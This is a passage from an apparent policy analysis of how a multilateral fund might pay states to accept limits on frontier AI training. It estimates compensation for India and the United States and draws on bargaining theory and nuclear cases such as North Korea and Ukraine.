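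| Threshold in operations | Source | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 | Bilge | 7 hours |
| 10^24 | Trager and colleagues | 3 days |
| 10^25 | PauseAI, and the EU's AI Act | 29 days |
| 10^26 | The Biden administration's executive order | 9½ months |

A data centre could complete twelve forbidden runs at the 10^25 threshold between annual inspections. To verify compliance reliably before the fund released a tranche, inspectors would need continuous meter records or a permanent presence on site.

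The threshold also affects how many countries the fund has to pay. At 10^21, a single server with eight of these chips would reach the limit in less than four days, so a university laboratory could exceed it. At 10^26, only the owners of large data centres would have anything to give up.

The Multilateral Fund's penalty clause would not work as well in an AI agreement. A country that broke the agreement could produce a model worth far more than its next tranche of funding in one training run, and it would still have the model after losing the money.

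### Paying in compute

Many governments want computing power, so donors might offer chips instead of cash. Unlike the factory machines that the Multilateral Fund pays for, those chips are the equipment that the AI treaty is meant to control. Ten grants of 1,000 chips each would provide enough chips for the data centre in the table.

Donors could reduce this risk by keeping the chips at home and giving recipients remote access, or by offering the use of finished models. They could then cut off a country that broke the rules. Finke describes a more ambitious arrangement in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding those keys.

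But a supplier could also threaten to cut off access in a dispute over trade or military bases. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the main problems with benefit sharing.

Access to models through a fund must also be worth more than the access a country can get without joining. Dennis and colleagues note that ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems are already available in most countries. An AI fund would therefore have to subsidise access, or the leading countries would have to withhold their best systems from non-members. Withholding them would work somewhat like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, but it would reduce AI companies' sales.

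Another possible reward is a share in a joint laboratory. Bilge would reserve training above 10^23 operations for an international laboratory, and Miotti and Wasil would set the threshold at 10^24. Smaller countries could help govern the laboratory and use its results without owning the chips. That might appeal to governments that want a say in AI as well as access to it, as the voting rules agreed in London in 1990 may have appealed to India.

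### Assessed contributions

An AI fund could use the UN scale of assessments to divide its costs among countries as easily as the Multilateral Fund does. But the United States would probably be the largest contributor, and Congress would still have to approve its contribution.

The money could instead come from companies. The United Nations report suggests that large technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions. The report cites an airline ticket charge as an inspiration. That charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year, for Unitaid, a global health body. Passengers had to pay it, but a company could stop donating at any time.

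A compulsory levy would need laws in the countries where the companies are headquartered, so it would depend on many of the same governments. A levy on frontier training alone would raise less money as the treaty reduced that training. A charge on all large data centres would provide steadier revenue, because the centres would keep serving other customers.

Companies might prefer to contribute free computing time, which creates the same accounting problem as climate loans. A company could report a contribution of $100 million, based on its list price, for computing that cost it $40 million to supply. It would also be training future customers. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* warns that any voluntary AI fund must prevent conflicts of interest. A sensible precaution would be to keep contributing companies off the committee that sets limits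 and judges breaches.

Bonds could help if donors lose interest in a fund. The UN report describes a scheme in which governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, and Gavi, the vaccine alliance, receives the cash at once. In its first five years, the scheme nearly doubled Gavi's funding. An AI fund financed this way could keep paying recipients after an election in a donor country. But donors would still owe the money if the treaty collapsed, so they might be reluctant to sign up.

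### A faster calendar

The Multilateral Fund's budget is set every three years, which may be too slow for AI. Miotti and Wasil propose reviewing the compute threshold at least once a year, and other researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues suggest doing so every couple of months. Finke recommends letting members leave on four months' notice, so they can respond if a country outside the treaty begins to catch up.

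With such a short notice period, a country could take the money and leave. If the fund paid a country $12 million each January for the year ahead, and the country gave notice the next day, it would be free of the limits in May and would keep the $8 million meant for the remaining eight months. The fund could avoid this by paying quarterly in arrears, after inspectors had checked the records. Donors could still budget for three years at a time if they gave a committee a reserve to spend between their meetings.

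### Whether a modest offer could work

The best argument for an AI fund is that most countries will never build frontier systems. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues placed frontier developers mainly in the United States and China, with companies in France, Canada and the Emirates trying to catch up. Most other governments would be giving up something they had neither the means nor the plans to do. Most of what they want from AI, such as trained staff and better public services, requires far less compute than the higher thresholds allow. A modest offer could therefore make joining worthwhile for them without undermining the treaty.

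Their membership would still be useful. If the leading countries limited training at home, developers might move it elsewhere, just as clearing can move from a protected forest to an unprotected one. A host country needs electricity, land and imported chips, but not an AI industry of its own.

The main danger is that the fund would pay countries for promises they would have kept anyway. A country with no large data centre can meet a compute cap by doing nothing, as a forest country can meet its target when its reference level is inflated. The treaty might then gain many members but restrain compute very little, as in the economic models where large coalitions held together only with members that mattered little. Countries with cheap energy, plenty of capital and AI ambitions matter more, but a small grant is unlikely to interest them. The Emirates, for example, are already financing AI projects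 abroad.

Capacity-building could also make restraint more expensive later, because a country with more engineers and data centres has more to gain from leaving the agreement. The fund would do little about the rivalry between the United States and China.

These are good reasons not to promote restraint by spreading grants evenly across the developing world. They are weaker objections to a fund that concentrates on countries likely to host oversized training runs, pays for inspection and import controls, and offers access to models in return for a ban on hosting such runs. Inspectors could check compliance with the ban, and most governments could accept it without giving up much. A country that could compete in developing advanced AI itself would need a separate and much larger offer.

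## What buying restraint on frontier AI might cost

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what a state would need to receive to give up frontier AI. Economists have estimated the cost of delaying AI, but as a loss to one economy or to investors rather than as a payment between governments. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (September 2026) reported finding little good analysis even of how much benefit the world would lose for each year of slower development.

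### What delay would cost

The most detailed estimate comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) simulated two economies from 2025 to 2045. In one, AI only assists human workers. In the other, AI agents can replace workers and researchers, and can copy themselves as computing power grows. Over 1,000 runs with different assumptions, output grew by an average of 5.8 per cent a year with agents and 2.0 per cent without them. By 2045, the economy with agents was about 3.6 times as large as the one without.

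Sytsma then calculated that the benefits of forgoing agents, such as greater safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for the lost output. The lower figure, about $32 trillion for the United States, applies to a very cautious planner, who gives little weight to the few runs with explosive growth. If agents could start copying themselves a month earlier, that would be worth about 5 per cent of GDP, or $1.4 trillion.

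The model assumes that the agents are safe and that displaced workers find something else to do, so it counts the benefits of AI without most of the costs. It also covers a single advanced economy, so it can't show what one country would lose by stopping while others continued.

*Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a blog post by a private investor writing as Bayesian Investor, models a two-year international pause starting in 2028. In the model, American shares immediately lose 27.8 per cent of their value, or about $20 trillion. The AI revenue lost by 2040 is worth $112 trillion in today's money, before subtracting companies' costs. This estimate assumes that without a pause, AI revenue would reach $200 trillion a year by 2040, more than the world's current annual output. With a four-year pause, shares fall only slightly further, by 29.6 per cent, probably because the model also assumes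 that regulation halves the pace of progress afterwards.

### India's AI programme

The environmental schemes suggest three ways to price such losses: incremental cost, forgone income and announced budgets. The estimates below are original calculations, and many inputs are assumptions, labelled as such. They cover an agreement that stops a country training frontier models for five years but lets it use its data centres for other work. They leave out military strength and political leverage, which have no market price.

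India is a useful test case because it is a middle-income country with a well-documented programme. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), the government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with ₹10,372 crore (₹103.72 billion) over five years, or about $1.15 billion at an assumed 90 rupees to the dollar. The mission offers researchers and start-ups advanced chips at ₹65 an hour, about a third of the world price.

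It also pays for Indian models. Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* describes EKA-1, which has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. A cap of 10^25, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would have allowed a run eight times as large. Under such a cap, India would mostly be paid to give up future plans, since it has no frontier training to stop.

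### Incremental cost

Adapted to AI, the ozone fund's incremental cost is

C = A − B + S,

where A is the extra cost of buying access to foreign models, B is what the country saves by not building its own, and S is the value of data centres and chips that it can no longer use.

| Item for India | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A: access for 3 million people at $120 a year, for five years | $1.80 billion | Assumed; half of India's 6 million technology workers |
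| B: budget for foundation models | −$0.22 billion | ₹1,971 crore, from the mission's budget |
| S: a tenth of the value of 45,000 chips at $30,000 each | $0.14 billion | Number of chips from Financial Express; price and share assumed |
| Total | $1.72 billion | |

Access accounts for nearly all of this total. If the leading countries supplied access free, the total would fall to about −$80 million, so India would save money by joining. The saving would be smaller in practice, because India has already spent some of the budget.

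Compensation would also depend on who owns the assets. Google is building a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, and Amazon is investing $8.3 billion in a data centre in Maharashtra. If the agreement destroyed a tenth of the value of both, the loss would be $2.3 billion, more than the total in the table. Under the ozone fund's rules, which deduct the foreign-owned share, India could not claim any of it.

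### Forgone income

When Ecuador priced its Yasuní offer, it knew roughly how much oil it had, whereas India cannot know whether it would ever build a frontier model. The chance of success, p, therefore has to enter the formula:

F = p × the sum of [yearly profit ÷ (1 + r)^t],

where r is the discount rate and t the number of years until the profit arrives.

If a successful Indian developer earned profits of $10 billion a year for ten years, starting in the sixth year, those profits would be worth $45.7 billion today, discounted at the 8 per cent rate Sytsma uses. With an assumed 5 per cent chance of success, India's expected loss from restraint is $2.3 billion.

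The 5 per cent figure is a guess. Bernstein, an investment research firm, has warned that global technology companies could sideline India's effort, according to Outlook Business' *Explained*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) gives a more hopeful view of mid-sized economies if they pool their computing power and talent, but adds that they would probably need much more investment to keep up as the frontier moves.

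The formula also ignores the money India would lose if it tried and failed. If the attempt cost $3 billion, India would spend more than it could expect to earn, so on income alone it would be better off stopping without any payment. Governments have other reasons to try, such as independence from foreign suppliers, and would probably raise them in negotiations.

### Announced budgets

A third method takes a country's spending plans as evidence of how much it values its programme:

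W = announced budget × the share aimed at frontier AI.

The difficulty is deciding what to include.

| What counts | Rupees, in crore | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models only | 1,971 | $0.22 billion |
| Models and computing | 6,535 | $0.73 billion |
| The whole IndiaAI Mission | 10,372 | $1.15 billion |
| The mission at its reported future size | about 20,000 | $2.2 billion |
| The current mission and the new chip programme | 137,372 | $15.3 billion |

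The figure for the future size comes from unnamed sources cited in Outlook Business. The chip programme is Semicon 2.0, which the Indian cabinet approved in July with a budget of ₹127,000 crore, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). It supports semiconductors for many uses, so counting all of it would be generous to India. The largest figure is seventy times the smallest.

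Budgets are also a poor guide to capacity. PMIndia's *Cabinet Approves Ambitious IndiaAI Mission to Strengthen the AI Innovation Ecosystem* set a target of at least 10,000 chips for the original budget, but by June 2026 the mission had more than 45,000.

A government's budget for a programme is roughly the least it thinks the programme is worth. But if the government stops the programme, it keeps the unspent money, so it needs compensation only for the programme's value above that amount. A fund that matched the budget could pay far too much or far too little.

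### The same methods for the United States

The United States hosts several leading developers, and private companies do most of the spending. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* based that total on the four companies' plans after their first-quarter results, and put their 2025 spending at $410 billion. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026).

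Revenue figures are less certain. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources, and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relies on a single unnamed source. Together they imply that the two companies' combined revenue is about $135 billion a year.

| Method | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | A fifth of the four companies' 2025 and 2026 investment loses all its value | $227 billion |
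| Forgone income | Without limits, OpenAI and Anthropic would average four times their present revenue over ten years; with limits, they stay where they are. Profit is 25 per cent of revenue, discounted at 8 per cent | $679 billion |
| Announced budgets | The four companies spend $725 billion a year for five years, a fifth of it on frontier training | $725 billion |

The first figure includes only stranded equipment, because the United States would have no foreign supplier of better models. The second uses a 100 per cent chance of success, because the companies are already at the frontier. The first and third figures are somewhat too high for the United States alone, because the four companies also build abroad, as Google and Amazon are doing in India.

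In a working paper, Wachter applies the logic of the third method to the whole economy and infers that productivity would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 for the industry's latest investments to break even. Investors may be wrong, so this is evidence of what they expect rather than of how much AI will raise productivity.

### Which assumption matters most

The chance of success matters a good deal for India, but far less than continued access to foreign AI. The table uses an assumed Indian GDP of $4 trillion.

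| Case | India's loss |
|---|---|
| Access continues, 1 per cent chance of success | $0.5 billion |
| Access continues, 5 per cent chance | $2.3 billion |
| Access continues, 20 per cent chance | $9.1 billion |
| Access ends, AI has a small effect on growth | $92 billion |
| Access ends, AI has a large effect on growth | $4.8 trillion |

The small effect comes from Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, which Wachter cites, that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 per cent over ten years. The calculation spreads that gain evenly over the decade and discounts it at 8 per cent. The large effect is Sytsma's lower figure of 1.2 times GDP, which covers twenty years. Both estimates are for rich economies, so they are only a rough guide to India.

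If access ends, the main uncertainty is how much AI would have added to growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts that AI will add from 0.1 to 30 per cent to annual growth over the next decade. The American estimate also depends mainly on this effect. It rises from $679 billion in lost profits to $32 trillion on Sytsma's model, because most of the gains would go to the companies and people who use AI.

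A fund could satisfy the participation constraint by paying less than this. If a worldwide cap held whether or not India signed, India couldn't get better foreign models by staying out, because nobody would be making them. By signing, it would give up only its own chance of reaching the frontier, so a few billion dollars might be enough even if the cap cost it much more.

The United States and China are in a different position, because either could probably wreck the agreement by refusing to join. Each would therefore compare the agreement with what it expected from continuing the race, including the danger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals that both prefer a joint pause to a race, so neither needs a payment to accept one. But Gan assumes the payoffs that produce this result, and writes that "no evidence guides" the values placed on survival and strategic control.

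### Who could afford it

TEAP reports that the Multilateral Fund had approved $4.38 billion by the end of 2025. India's incremental cost is about two-fifths of that amount, and its forgone income is about half. The American estimates are 50 to 165 times the Fund's total. The four technology companies plan to invest $4.38 billion about every two days in 2026.

An agreement that included only countries like India would therefore be cheap by the industry's standards but expensive by those of environmental donors. If the reported figures are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in $2.3 billion in about six days. Donors agreed to only $360 million in new contributions for the ozone fund's next three years, for all developing countries together.

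Governments could justify much larger sums if they took the danger seriously. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers spend to save a life. On that basis, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. The paper concludes that spending 5 per cent of GDP a year to reduce catastrophic risk from AI could be justified.

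Sytsma's median estimate is that delaying frontier AI by a year would cost about 60 per cent of GDP. Reducing everyone's risk of death by 0.6 percentage points, or possibly less, would be enough to justify that cost. People who disagree about a pause may therefore disagree mainly about whether it would reduce the risk by that much.

### Why countries would overstate their plans

Each method gives claimants a reason to exaggerate something different. Under the forgone-income formula, India could add $6.8 billion to its claim by persuading the fund that its chance of success was 20 per cent instead of 5, and inspectors can't check that probability the way they can count chips.

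If the fund paid according to budgets, governments would announce larger ones. They can do so easily, and it can be hard to tell how much money they have committed. India's February 2026 budget provided ₹1,000 crore for the first year of the new chip programme, less than 1 per cent of the total that the cabinet approved in July. Outlook Business gives ₹20,000 crore in one place as the size of the IndiaAI Mission after its enlargement and in another as the sum to be doubled. India had no compensation to gain from these figures, but a fund would give every applicant a reason to choose the larger one.

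A fund that paid for equipment might pay for chips that nobody uses. By August the Indian government had approved 9.3 million hours of subsidised computing for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Running continuously, 45,000 chips could supply that in nine days. The companies that provide the chips may have other customers, so the remaining capacity is not necessarily idle. But a fund that paid per chip would pay for far more computing than India's programme has approved.

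Reimbursing only money already spent would deter governments from announcing projects they do not intend to build, but it could encourage wasteful building. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on a data centre that would be worth $600 million for permitted work. If the fund refunds half the cost, the government makes $100 million on a project it might not otherwise have built. A cut-off date for eligible spending prevents this only if governments do not anticipate it.

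### Why a high offer attracts claimants

A higher offer costs more per country and also attracts more countries. Suppose an offer of $0.5 billion per country would attract two governments with real AI programmes, while $2.3 billion would attract ten, including some that had planned nothing serious. The offer is less than five times as large, but the total cost rises from $1 billion to $23 billion.

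Countries that can't develop frontier AI themselves but could host foreign companies' training runs might also claim payment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that a country outside an agreement could become an unregulated "compute haven", and a government with cheap electricity could demand money for not becoming one. Its threat would be more believable if it had already signed contracts with foreign companies, so offering payment could encourage the deals the fund was meant to prevent.

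Mid-sized countries could also demand higher payments by working together. If ten countries each had a 2 per cent chance of reaching the frontier alone but a 40 per cent chance together, their combined claim on the same expected profits would double. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues more generally that agreement will become harder as AI development spreads, because there will be "more individual actors to appease".

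The fund could limit claims by compensating countries with access to models, which is worth little to a government that doesn't intend to use them. Members could also refuse to sell advanced chips to countries outside the agreement. Those countries would then be less likely to succeed in developing frontier AI, so they couldn't demand as much compensation.

### Why the price rises as AI improves

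As AI improves, the profits a country would give up increase, and often so does its chance of earning them. OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The unconfirmed figure for September 2026 is more than three times that. If India's expected profits and its chance of success both doubled, its claim would rise from $2.3 billion to $9.1 billion.

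Monitoring also becomes more expensive the longer a pause lasts. In Gan's model, chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less time to overtake the frozen frontier. The weaker rival would need 12 months at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. Inspectors then have less time to catch the cheating, so both countries have to pay for closer monitoring.

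By Gan's formula, each country's monitoring cost rises from 0.86 to 1.80 over those two years, in model units that do not convert to dollars. Each country gains only 1.50 from the pause, so after about 19 months monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. Outsiders could keep the agreement going at the two-year mark by paying each country the 0.30 difference, but they would have to pay more each year as the monitoring cost rose.

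A fund could try to avoid later increases by fixing the payment early, but the payment would become less attractive as AI grew more valuable, as Ecuador's price did when oil prices rose. Linking payments to AI companies' revenue would keep the offer attractive for longer, but donors would be promising a sum that could triple in a year.

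## Whether money can replace strategic power

When a refrigerator factory switches to isobutane, its country remains as strong as before. If donors later miss a payment, its government can press them just as hard. But a country that gives up a source of power, such as a weapons programme or the ability to train frontier AI, has less bargaining power in every later negotiation, including any over whether the payments continue. It might refuse a sum that covered all its lost income because it doubted that the money would keep coming.

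### Selling power in slices

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models this problem with two states that divide territory. In each period, state 1 proposes a division, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. A state with more territory is more likely to win a war, so any territory state 2 concedes makes state 1's next demand harder to resist, and state 1 cannot commit to stop making demands.

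Fearon found that state 2 doesn't fight at once, provided that small concessions cause only small shifts in power. State 1 takes the territory in pieces, each too small to be worth a war. Let c be state 2's cost of fighting and δ the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next period. In the simplest case, if territory had no effect on power, state 2 would concede c(1 − δ) of it and state 1 would ask for no more. Because territory does affect power, state 2 concedes only c(1 − δ)² at a time. If c is 1 and δ is 0.9, state 2 would give up 10 per cent of the territory in total without this effect and 1 per cent per period with it.

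If a little extra land greatly improves a state's chances of winning a war, the weaker side gradually loses nearly everything, but if the effect is smaller, the two sides settle at a rough balance.

Dividing a concession into small steps fails when a single step shifts power sharply. Fearon's example is a river that protects a capital city. A state that loses its own bank can expect to lose the rest of its territory, so it may prefer war to giving up the first metre. Acquiring a nuclear weapon probably causes a similar shift. AI concessions could be easier to divide because negotiators can lower a compute cap in steps, unless some level of AI capability gives its owner a decisive advantage.

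*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power explain this breakdown and several others. A state can credibly promise its rival only what it could not take by force. If power is about to shift so far that this promise is worth less to the rival than fighting now, the rival fights, even though both would do better under a peaceful division.

Suppose countries A and B share an income of 100 this year and a total of 400 over the following years, ignoring interest. Either country can force a showdown this year, which would destroy a tenth of the 500 and give the winner the rest. A has a weapons programme and would have a 60 per cent chance of winning. If A gives up the programme, its chance of winning any later showdown falls to 20 per cent.

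| What A can get | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A showdown now | 60% of 450 | 270 |
| The whole of this year's income, as payment for disarming | | 100 |
| The most B can credibly leave A later | 400 − 80% of 360 | 112 |
| B's best credible offer | 100 + 112 | 212 |

A refuses, although a split of 290 for A and 210 for B would leave both better off than a showdown. If disarming reduced A's chance of winning only to 40 per cent, B could credibly promise to leave A 184 later. B's best offer would then be 284, which A could accept.

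Money can make the first deal work if B pays enough of it early. If B borrowed 58 and paid A 158 at the start, A would end up with 270, as much as it expects from a showdown, and B would keep 230 instead of the 180 it expects from one. This is the argument for paying in advance, as the United States did in the seal treaty of 1911. But A would have to put the money where a stronger B could not seize it, and B would have to be sure that A could not take the money and restart the programme.

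### Why steady payments might work anyway

The best reply comes from the model of nuclear bargaining in William Spaniel's *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019). One state can pay to build a weapon, and its rival can offer concessions to stop it. The deal holds because the first state keeps the option of building. If the rival stops making concessions, the first state builds the weapon, and the two lose the money they had saved by not building.

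Suppose a weapon costs a country 60 to build this year and brings it 10 a year in better bargains from next year. If the country values each year's money at 90 per cent of the previous year's, those gains are worth 90 today, so building is worth 30 after costs. A payment of 3 a year for not building, starting now and continuing indefinitely, is also worth 30. If its rival pays slightly more than that, the country does better by not building. The rival also gains, since it pays about 3 a year instead of losing 10.

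Payments are useful only in a middle range. If the weapon cost 95, the country would not build it anyway. If the rival could credibly threaten to attack first, the threat would be enough to stop the country from building. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), an account of an earlier version of the model, adds that if the weapon were too cheap, the country could demand so much that the rival would lose interest in paying.

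The model assumes that the rival can see any attempt to build. If the country could build in secret, it could collect the 3 a year while it worked towards the 10. The model also assumes that the rival cares enough about the future to keep paying. If the rival stopped, it would save 3 this year but lose a net 7 in every later year, so it keeps paying if it values next year's money at more than 30 per cent of this year's. That condition is easy to meet when the weapon takes a year to build. If it took ten years, the rival could save 3 a year for a decade before it suffered any harm, which might appeal to a government facing an election.

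The country must also expect to remain able to build, because a rival may stop paying once building is no longer possible (Spaniel 2016, *Bargaining Over the Bomb*). In the example, if the country's chance to build ended this year, it would want all 30 now. Spaniel (2019), in *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, applies similar reasoning to the Soviet Union, which built its bomb while the United States was too exhausted by the Second World War to attack, because Moscow feared an American attack later.

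Powell's rivals and Spaniel's can reach opposite results because A, in the first example, loses its programme and cannot get it back, whereas Spaniel's recipient can always resume building. A buyer who insists on permanent surrender removes the recipient's threat to resume building, which would have kept the payments coming.

### North Korea's freeze

In October 1994 North Korea signed the Agreed Framework with the United States and froze the reactors and reprocessing plant that could give it plutonium for bombs. In return, a US-led consortium would build two power reactors of a type less suited to weapons, by a target date of 2003, and deliver 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished. South Korea and Japan would pay most of the reactors' cost of about $4.6 billion.

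North Korea did not have to dismantle its old reactors until the new ones were nearly ready, so it kept its leverage while it waited. The plutonium freeze lasted eight years, with international inspectors on site. But the US Congress disliked paying for the oil, deliveries often ran late, and the builders did not pour the first reactor's concrete until August 2002.

By then North Korea had secretly begun work on enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. American officials confronted it in October 2002, and the consortium suspended oil deliveries the next month. North Korea soon expelled the inspectors and announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first bomb in 2006. The consortium had spent more than $1.5 billion on reactors it never completed, and the United States had contributed about $400 million, mainly for oil.

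The outcome fits Spaniel's assumptions fairly well. Of North Korea's two programmes, payment restrained only the one that inspectors could watch. The reason North Korea cheated is less clear. Late deliveries gave it a reason to doubt the Americans, but it may have wanted a bomb whatever they paid.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a clearer test of whether the payer will keep its side of a deal. Iran accepted limits and inspections, and other countries agreed to lift economic sanctions. As Wasil and colleagues recount, the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Iran began to breach the limits as the pressure grew. In Spaniel's model, Iran's ability to resume restricted nuclear work should have kept the United States in the deal. But the Trump administration thought the deal too weak to be worth keeping, so that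 threat did little to deter it from leaving.

### Ukraine's surrender

Ukraine gave up all its nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were in Ukraine, the third-largest strategic nuclear arsenal in the world. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send them all to Russia. It would get fuel for its nuclear power stations in return for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States promised at least $175 million to help dismantle missiles and silos. In March President Clinton raised American aid to $700 million, half of it for dismantling.

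Ukraine also wanted protection. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine in June 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

The money and fuel were the reliable part of the bargain, because Ukraine could receive them as it shipped the warheads. The promise about borders depended on Russia's continued restraint towards a neighbour that had just become weaker, which is the kind of promise Powell warns against. The memorandum provided for consultations if a dispute arose, and for action through the UN Security Council in the event of nuclear aggression, but Russia can veto Council action.

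Ukraine's warheads may have been worth less than their number suggests. Moscow held the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed years and a lot of money to take control of the weapons and maintain them. It would also have faced isolation while its economy was collapsing. The case therefore does not prove that Ukraine could have deterred the invasion by refusing the deal, but it is strong evidence that aid cannot replace a security guarantee, and other governments have surely noticed.

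### Halons and military exemptions

Environmental treaties seldom limited anything of military value, but halons were an exception. Armed forces used these chemicals in tanks, ships and aircraft because they could put out a fire in a fraction of a second without poisoning the crew. Developed countries nevertheless stopped making halons at the end of 1993, two years before they stopped making CFCs.

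The Montreal Protocol limits new supplies of halons but not the use of existing ones, so armed forces could go on using recycled halon. The American military set up a reserve for its own equipment. European Union law still permits halons in some military vehicles and aircraft, with end dates as late as 2040. The Protocol's parties can also allow new production for uses essential to health, safety or the functioning of society.

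Climate negotiators went further in Kyoto in 1997, when they agreed to leave emissions from multilateral military operations under the UN Charter out of countries' totals. Under the Paris Agreement, governments still have wide discretion over how much they report about their armed forces.

Nobody offered armies money to give up halons altogether, so the record does not show how much it would have taken. When governments wrote the rules on halons, they accepted limits on ordinary uses but kept what their armed forces needed. They would probably seek similar exemptions in AI talks. Those would be far more damaging than the ones for halons, because a military data centre can train the same models as a civilian one.

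### A model of joining an AI agreement

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study processors that could sit alongside AI chips and verify or restrict what they do. An appendix asks when two rival powers would join an agreement that used them. A state prefers the agreement when

V × (1 − d) × w < 1.

Here V is the value of winning the AI race, on a scale where living under the agreement is worth 1 and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. The race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and if it doesn't, the state wins with probability w.

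Aarne and Petrie suggest a V of up to 1.5 and a d of at least 10 per cent. If V is 1.5 and d is 10 per cent, a state joins unless its chance of winning is above 74 per cent. They base d partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. V is largely a judgement. It would be between 2 and 10 for a government that valued each extra unit of territory and resources as much as the last, and near 1 for one that mainly wanted to keep what it had.

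A payment raises the agreement's value above 1, so the state joins if the payment is at least V × (1 − d) × w − 1. The results below follow from this condition.

| Type of state | V | d | w | Value of racing | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched rival | 1.5 | 10% | 50% | 0.68 | none |
| Clear leader | 1.5 | 10% | 80% | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| Clear leader, more afraid | 1.5 | 20% | 80% | 0.96 | none |
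| Evenly matched rival seeking dominance | 4 | 10% | 50% | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| Leader seeking dominance | 4 | 10% | 80% | 2.88 | 1.88 |
| Leader seeking dominance, very afraid | 4 | 70% | 80% | 0.96 | none |

Payment changes the decision only for the clear leader in the second row, and even there it is expensive. Payments are measured as a share of everything the state has under the agreement. Using national output as a rough measure of that, a payment of 0.08 would cost more than $2 trillion a year for the United States, over fifteen times the climate finance that the OECD counted for 2024. If the leader thought the outcome it fears was ten percentage points more likely, that would have the same effect without any payment. The leader seeking dominance would want a payment worth nearly twice everything it had under the agreement, which nobody could provide.

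When d is higher than 1 − 1/V, fear alone should lead even a state that is certain to win to prefer the agreement. That threshold is 33 per cent when V is 1.5 and 75 per cent when V is 4.

All these results assume that both sides stop. If only one stopped, it would probably lose, and its position would be worth close to 0 instead of 1. Even the evenly matched rival in the first row would then need a payment of 0.68, and it would have to trust a much stronger country to keep paying. Matched restraint preserves each side's power relative to the other, which money can't do here.

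Inspection matters for the same reason. A state that can cheat undetected for a long time might have a 90 per cent chance of winning. With V at 1.5 and d at 10 per cent, cheating would be worth 1.22, so the state would cheat. If inspectors caught it early enough to bring its chance of winning back to about 50 per cent, cheating would be worth 0.68, so it would not. A fund that wanted to influence the leading powers would therefore do better to pay for inspectors than to pay the powers themselves.

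The type of agreement also affects the odds. If chips only report their activity, the other side can respond quickly to a breach, but both sides still own large amounts of unrestricted compute and could start a dangerous race overnight. If the chips themselves block forbidden work, a state that bypasses the block may gain a long lead over rivals whose chips remain restricted.

The model probably makes agreement look slightly too easy. Aarne and Petrie concede that governments would rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the clear leader would need 0.17, about twice as much.

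### Three kinds of state

Most countries have no prospect of building frontier AI, so they have no strategic position to give up, and a modest fund could satisfy them. If donors later defaulted, such a country would be roughly where it started, as would a country that had converted a factory under an environmental treaty.

States that might reach the frontier, perhaps India, France or the Emirates, are closest to Spaniel's middle range. Trying is expensive and likely to fail, so a steady payment could be worth more to them than the attempt. But their bargaining position may not last. If the leading countries were about to cut off exports of advanced chips, a government might rush to build before the cutoff. If it signed instead, the leading countries could stop paying once it had fallen too far behind to catch up. Letting it keep its engineers and permitted data centres would preserve some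 of its leverage, but would also let it break the agreement faster.

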